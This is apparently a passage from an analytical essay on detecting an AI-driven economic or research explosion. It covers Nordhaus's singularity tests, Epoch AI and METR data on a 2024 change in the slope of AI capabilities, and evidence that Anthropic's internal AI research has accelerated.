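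Even an abrupt threshold of the kind in unified growth theory may give no warning signal. In the earlier numerical example, parents pay for schooling only when progress is above 4 per cent per generation. Below that, progress returns to its resting value one generation after a small shock, whether that value is 2 or 3.9 per cent. Because schooling starts suddenly at one point, recovery doesn't slow as the resting value nears the threshold. If some parents bought a little schooling when progress was well below 4 per cent, recovery could slow and provide a signal.

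The research law gives a less obvious result. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their computing power grows at a steady rate x. If g is the growth rate of software efficiency, then

growth rate of g = λx + εg

Below the threshold, ε is negative and the growth rate g settles at λx/|ε|. Small departures from that value fade at the rate λx, whatever the value of ε. With λ at 0.7 and computing power growing at 30 per cent a year, they fade at 21 per cent a year. But g settles at 42 per cent a year when ε is −0.5 and at 210 per cent when ε is −0.1, so an observer would do better to watch the growth rate than the fluctuations around it.

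Fast growth can also end with little notice. *The Invisible Cliff* models farmers who settle empty land. Their numbers grow at a high, constant rate until shortly before food runs short, and they have few ways to foresee the shortage more than several generations ahead.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

Economists can look for changes that should come before an explosion in output. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines a singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year and asks whether information technology could cause it. The answer depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace labour with computers and other information capital. If it is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income until output is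 nearly proportional to capital. The growth rate then rises without limit, because output is invested in more capital and each unit of capital keeps getting more productive.

In his simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth goes off the chart after about 70 years but is still finite at every date, because the growth rate rises exponentially. Output is a double exponential, so this "singularity" isn't a hyperbola.

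Nordhaus also considers whether demand alone could speed up growth, if consumers kept moving their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. Across 89 kinds of American consumption since 1929, spending tended to move away from those goods, which slowed growth by around 0.1 per cent a year. His six tests of production are more relevant to whether a transition could be recognised while it is happening.

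| Indicator | Prediction if a singularity is approaching | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, with too much uncertainty to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Highest in the 1950s; about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100 per cent | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
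| Capital compared with output | Rising faster and faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100 per cent | Rising, mostly because of intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology, in case official figures miss its benefits | Accelerating | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share reaches 80 per cent. Extending the recent trend in that share puts this around 2100, and using the share of information capital puts it more than a century away. Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on a 2015 draft, Hanson was harsher, counting four of the six predictions as rejected.

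The tests are better for checking whether a transition is under way than for forecasting when one will happen. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows as a power of effective capital per worker, and the exponent is 0.2 when the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Going from a 40 to an 80 per cent capital share multiplies the ratio by 6, so effective capital per worker has to grow by 6^5, or about 7,800-fold. That takes a little over 70 years at 13 per cent a year but only 22 years at 50 per cent. Extrapolating the past trend therefore gives the right date only if information capital doesn't start improving faster, and under the singularity hypothesis it would.

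Some of the indicators also do little to distinguish between hypotheses. Capital's share can rise because of housing costs or measurement errors, and Nordhaus notes that productivity growth could speed up for reasons unrelated to computers. The tests also do not cover every route to an explosion. AI research could accelerate inside a few companies for a year or more before it noticeably affected national productivity.

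Nordhaus's journal version (2021) was published before AI systems did much programming. Jones and colleagues' productivity data run to 2022 and show no acceleration either. Neither can rule out a change that began later, so more recent evidence has to come mainly from AI itself.

### A change of slope in 2024

For a test of AI progress to be useful, researchers should state beforehand what each hypothesis predicts, as Nordhaus did. If the slope changes only once, progress should follow a new, steeper straight line, whereas if acceleration continues, the curve should keep getting steeper.

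The longest broad series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI systems complete with a 50 per cent success rate, show a similar acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

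Since then the index has risen in a straight line. Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. That is evidence for a one-off change, at least among published models. If equal steps on the index represent equal percentage gains in ability, the record looks more like a switch between growth modes than a hyperbola.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a hyperbola, on four measures of ability. The researchers used hindcasts to score each curve's forecasts of the next six months. On three of the measures, the best overall choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several curves with continuing acceleration did nearly as well on individual measures. On the fourth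 measure, a set of programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. The three measures on which progress sped up are mostly about mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

As with the English productivity data, the method may favour steps. Epoch AI acknowledges that one of its methods assumes a single break, while real accelerations might be more continuous. The forum post *General capability* raises the more basic problem that the spacing of the index depends on modelling assumptions, much as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line upwards or straighten a curve, creating or removing continuing acceleration, but it can't remove a sharp corner. The break in 2024 is therefore stronger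 evidence than the straightness of the line since then.

Time horizons have more natural units, but the longest ones have reached the limit of what the tests can measure reliably. Globaia reports that the longest horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and that METR flags measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. That is about 15 doublings, or one every six months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 34 hours by October 2026, about twice what the tests can measure well. A slowdown, steady growth and hyperbolic growth could all give the same result, "more than 16 hours".

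### Has progress at Anthropic doubled its pace?

The strongest evidence of a later acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures for its models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The company measures this against a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

METR's November study measured that pace with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*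 (2026).

The interval around the 1.9 estimate is too wide to show whether the pace has passed 2. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against the policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

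The factor also depends on the baseline. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 30 per cent higher, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. Surveys are not an adequate alternative. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

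Zvi accepts that the data from published models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after, rather than a new slope or continuing acceleration. Data from unreleased models make a single jump much harder to believe. Including the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, the figure Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. If the slope had changed only once, new data should on average leave the estimate unchanged, so the increase is a slight hint of continuing acceleration, though it is well within the margin of error.

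Suppose that equal steps on the index are equal percentage gains, and that the pace followed a hyperbola starting from its old level in October 2025. To average 1.9 times the old pace over the year, it would have to reach more than four times the old pace by October 2026, which is above METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3. If the average was only 1.5, the low end of the interval, the pace in October 2026 would be 2.4 times the old one, which is within METR's range. That curve would then reach about 8 times the old pace by April 2027 and diverge around the middle of that year, while a one-off change would leave the pace near 2 times the old one. Another six months of data could therefore distinguish a hyperbola from a one-off change, even with errors as large as METR's.

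Those data would have to include internal models, which outsiders can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. One of the unreleased models had finished training in July, so by early November the public record was at least three months behind. In the example with doubling-sized improvements, an ideal observer reaches a verdict an average of 1.7 months before the explosion. With a three-month delay, her verdict would usually come after it.
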